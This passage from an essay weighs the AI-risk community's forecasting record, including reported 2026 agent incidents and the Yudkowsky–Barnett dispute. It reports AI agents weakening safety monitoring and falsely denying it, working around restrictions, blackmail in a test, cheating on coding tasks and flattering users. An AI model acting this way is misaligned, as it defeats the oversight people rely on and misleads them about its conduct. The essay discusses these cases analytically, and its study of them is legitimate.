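Believers in AI risk also expected capable machines to do things their builders didn't want, and by 2026 AI companies were reporting such behavior in their own systems. By mid-October of that year, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In two cases it described that month, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

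Companies have little reason to invent stories like these about their own products, so the cases are good evidence that such behaviour happens, but weaker evidence about its cause. OpenAI suggested that its agents might simply have been too persistent but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task still has the goal its user gave it, but puts too little weight on everything else the user wants. That is a small version of the Riemann Hypothesis story in *Creating Friendly AI*. Unlike in the story, the companies noticed and could change the agents afterwards. Yudkowsky told the Extropians in 2000 that nobody would get a second attempt, but he was talking about machines that people couldn't stop, and these agents weren't nearly that capable.

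### The programmers who were going to write it

The Singularity Institute's founders wrongly expected a handful of programmers to write a program that would then rewrite itself. The leading AI systems are instead neural networks that huge companies train on enormous amounts of text, and nobody writes their knowledge or goals line by line.

Early plans for Friendly AI mistakenly assumed that a few people could build a superintelligence with ordinary computers. If they could, one project might get far ahead before anyone else noticed. A project that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips is much harder to hide, and several companies have stayed fairly close to each other so far. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so runaway self-improvement may still happen in a form that the early plans didn't describe.

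### Whether the problem was understanding or caring

In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting device. Someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the building explodes and throws her body a long way. To make the wish safe, the person would have to list everything else they care about, which would include most human values. A chatbot given this case today will immediately explain what went wrong. If the early worry was that machines couldn't understand what people value, it was wrong about the machines built so far.

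Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, argued in 2023 that people at MIRI should admit this and worry less. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, only that it would care about them. They had a good case, since Bostrom had said almost exactly this on the Extropians list in 1998, and a MIRI writer had written an essay about it in 2013.

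Barnett answered that they had missed his point. He agreed that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to understand. But MIRI had also thought it would be extremely hard for people to produce a usable description of their values beforehand, and a language model's judgements come close to being one. Much of the quarrel comes from treating three claims as one:

| Claim | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
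| Machines won't understand what people value | False of today's best models |
| People can't give a machine a usable description of their values | Doubtful for ordinary situations, untested for very strange ones |
| A machine that understands people's values may not act on them | Sometimes true of today's agents |

Barnett's best evidence concerns the description. It should make people somewhat more hopeful, because developers can use one model's judgements to train or monitor another. But a description that works well in ordinary situations may fail when a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest. A teacher who marks essays sensibly can still give top marks to a student who has learned which phrases she likes, and a superintelligence would search much harder than any student for ways to score well.

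MIRI's side and its critics can both cite old writings, because some fit what happened and others don't. The wish-granting device doesn't understand anything, so a reader in 2007 could easily have concluded that understanding was the problem. Yudkowsky may have meant something narrower, but people can't give him full credit for a prediction that so many of his readers took to mean something else.

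### Two readings of the same models

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book was a bestseller, but effective altruists had mixed reactions to it. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was disappointed. He had hoped the book would update the old arguments in light of modern machine learning and answer earlier criticism.

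*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) was the longest attack on the book's evidence, and a reader reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have a financial interest in AI development continuing.

Barnett and colleagues mostly agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what current models do. The online appendix to the pair's book mentions a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and others that flattered their users or encouraged their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think one would expect such behavior from a mind with "alien drives" that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all very human, and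 fairly rare in both people and chatbots.

Each side also discounts the evidence that the other finds most natural. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. The comparison is only partly fair, because people know a great deal about why colleagues bring cookies, and the colleague hasn't been rewarded millions of times for seeming kind.

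Their disagreement about training is more useful. The book compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that loves ice cream and uses contraception. Training might likewise produce a machine with goals nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can change only the genes, which don't record what a person learns in a lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

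This is a good reason to expect training to shape a machine's values more closely than evolution shaped people's. The match may still be imperfect, since agents that companies train to follow instructions sometimes don't follow them.

They also reject the idea that people will get only one try, because they expect a long middle stage between a program that anyone can switch off and a machine that can defeat humanity. They give the example of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during this middle stage, as they have with each generation of language models.

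One reader on the forum objected that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until machines are much more capable, so its absence today doesn't refute a logical argument that it will. Another thought the dispute about alien drives was beside the point, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish wishes could also be a disaster.

Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay before the 2026 incidents, and their remark that people rarely catch AI plotting to kill everyone is still true. The incidents do little to decide between the two readings. An agent that switches off its monitoring and lies about it could be an alien mind, or it could be acting like an employee who hates being checked on. The essay's central complaint, that a theory about future machines should also make falsifiable predictions about present ones, is fair. But their own theory has a similar problem, because almost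 any misbehaviour has a human precedent and would therefore fit it.

Whether advanced AI will kill everyone remains an open question. The world's survival until December 2026 is little evidence either way, because the book's claim is about machines more powerful than today's. Suppose a pessimist had put the chance of extinction by now at 2% and a sceptic had put it at zero. The pessimist would have given survival a 98% chance and the sceptic 100%, so the fact that the world has survived favours the sceptic by only about 1.02 to 1.

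### Trusting people who were right once

In 2026 a former *Vox* journalist who works for Coefficient Giving published an apology on the Effective Altruism Forum. People at a 2015 conference had talked about AI far more than he expected, and he wrote an article warning that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poverty and animals. He now thinks the warning was obviously a mistake. Several people he met there had staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important and went on to do influential work. He concluded that he should trust this community much more, even when its predictions sound crazy.

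He credited them specifically with being open to the idea that AI could change everything quite soon. They disagreed then, and still do, about how dangerous it is. He said he had dismissed them because he assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting to it. He had since learned that such institutions are poor at noticing this sort of change. Karnofsky had found much the same about AI researchers a decade earlier.

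Critics in the comments mostly accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress. One long-time sceptic, who had thought AI was "a nothingburger", admitted his mistake but doubted that AI safety work had reduced the danger. He thought companies would have studied how to control their products anyway, because customers want reliable ones. Another suggested that early worriers may have made things worse by getting future company leaders interested in AI and helping DeepMind and OpenAI get started. Defenders pointed to new government institutes, independent testing and a larger supply of trained researchers, but it is hard to know what would have happened without them.

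One reader wanted to extend the same trust to people who think AI systems might be conscious. They may deserve a hearing, but having been right about how fast AI would improve is very little evidence about consciousness, and it is weak evidence about extinction too. The journalist himself mentioned the Extropians' forecasts as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. Anyone who had decided in 1995 to trust people with bold ideas about technology would also have believed the forecast about asteroid eaters.

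The value of a correct bet depends on what the alternatives predicted. In 2021 and 2022 Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their estimates of whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems managed it in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by

0.16 / 0.08 = 2,

or two to one. Someone who had trusted both men equally on such questions should now put the chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide at about 67%. That is a real gain but a small one, and both men had thought the result unlikely. Seven wins of this size in a row would raise the odds to 128 to 1.

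But that would require the seven questions to be unrelated. Everything in the table of Todd's findings depends on how quickly AI improves, so anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on nearly all of it. Five such successes are little stronger as evidence than one or two. A large community with many different views will also always contain someone who turned out to be right, and people will remember that person's forecast best.

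### What a better record would contain

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored well-known futurists and found that most did poorly. Those who explained everything with one big idea generally had bad records, even when the idea was sound. Poor forecasters seldom examined their own errors and often used a few past hits to promote their next predictions. A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, relayed Luu's argument that these findings also count against longtermists' predictions. The warning is fair for a movement built on one big idea, although that idea has done better than most of those on Luu's list.

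Some members examine their errors. In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander reviewed his five-year predictions, calling them "terrible" and "doomed" before grading them. He wrote that predicting five years ahead had felt fifty times harder than predicting one year ahead, and that he had partly given up his usual clear probabilities for guesses. People tend to stop giving numbers for distant questions, where a record would be most useful.

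Open Philanthropy paid for a more systematic study, Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, which examined 769 forecasts from 17 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen. Each forecast looked at least ten years ahead. The analysts considered 761 clear enough to assess, but they could establish what had happened for only 435 and used 423 in their statistics. A similar study of essays and forum posts would probably have to exclude many more forecasts, because the writers seldom give a date or a probability.

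A similar study of AI risk could collect every dated claim that 20 leading believers and 20 of their critics made between 2000 and 2020. Judges who didn't know who made each claim would decide whether it came true, and the researchers would compare each group's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that current trends continue. The study would need to include forecasts about politics, medicine and the economy to find out whether the believers are good at forecasting or were just optimistic about progress in computing.

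In the dispute about the goals of current models, Yudkowsky and Barnett could each write down now what they expect agents to do in 2028. They might predict how often agents will deceive their users, whether more capable agents will do so more or less often, and whether any will act in ways that have no human precedent. There is some willingness to bet on AI predictions. Under the reposted essay, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against human-level AI arriving soon, and he already had a bet with another member.
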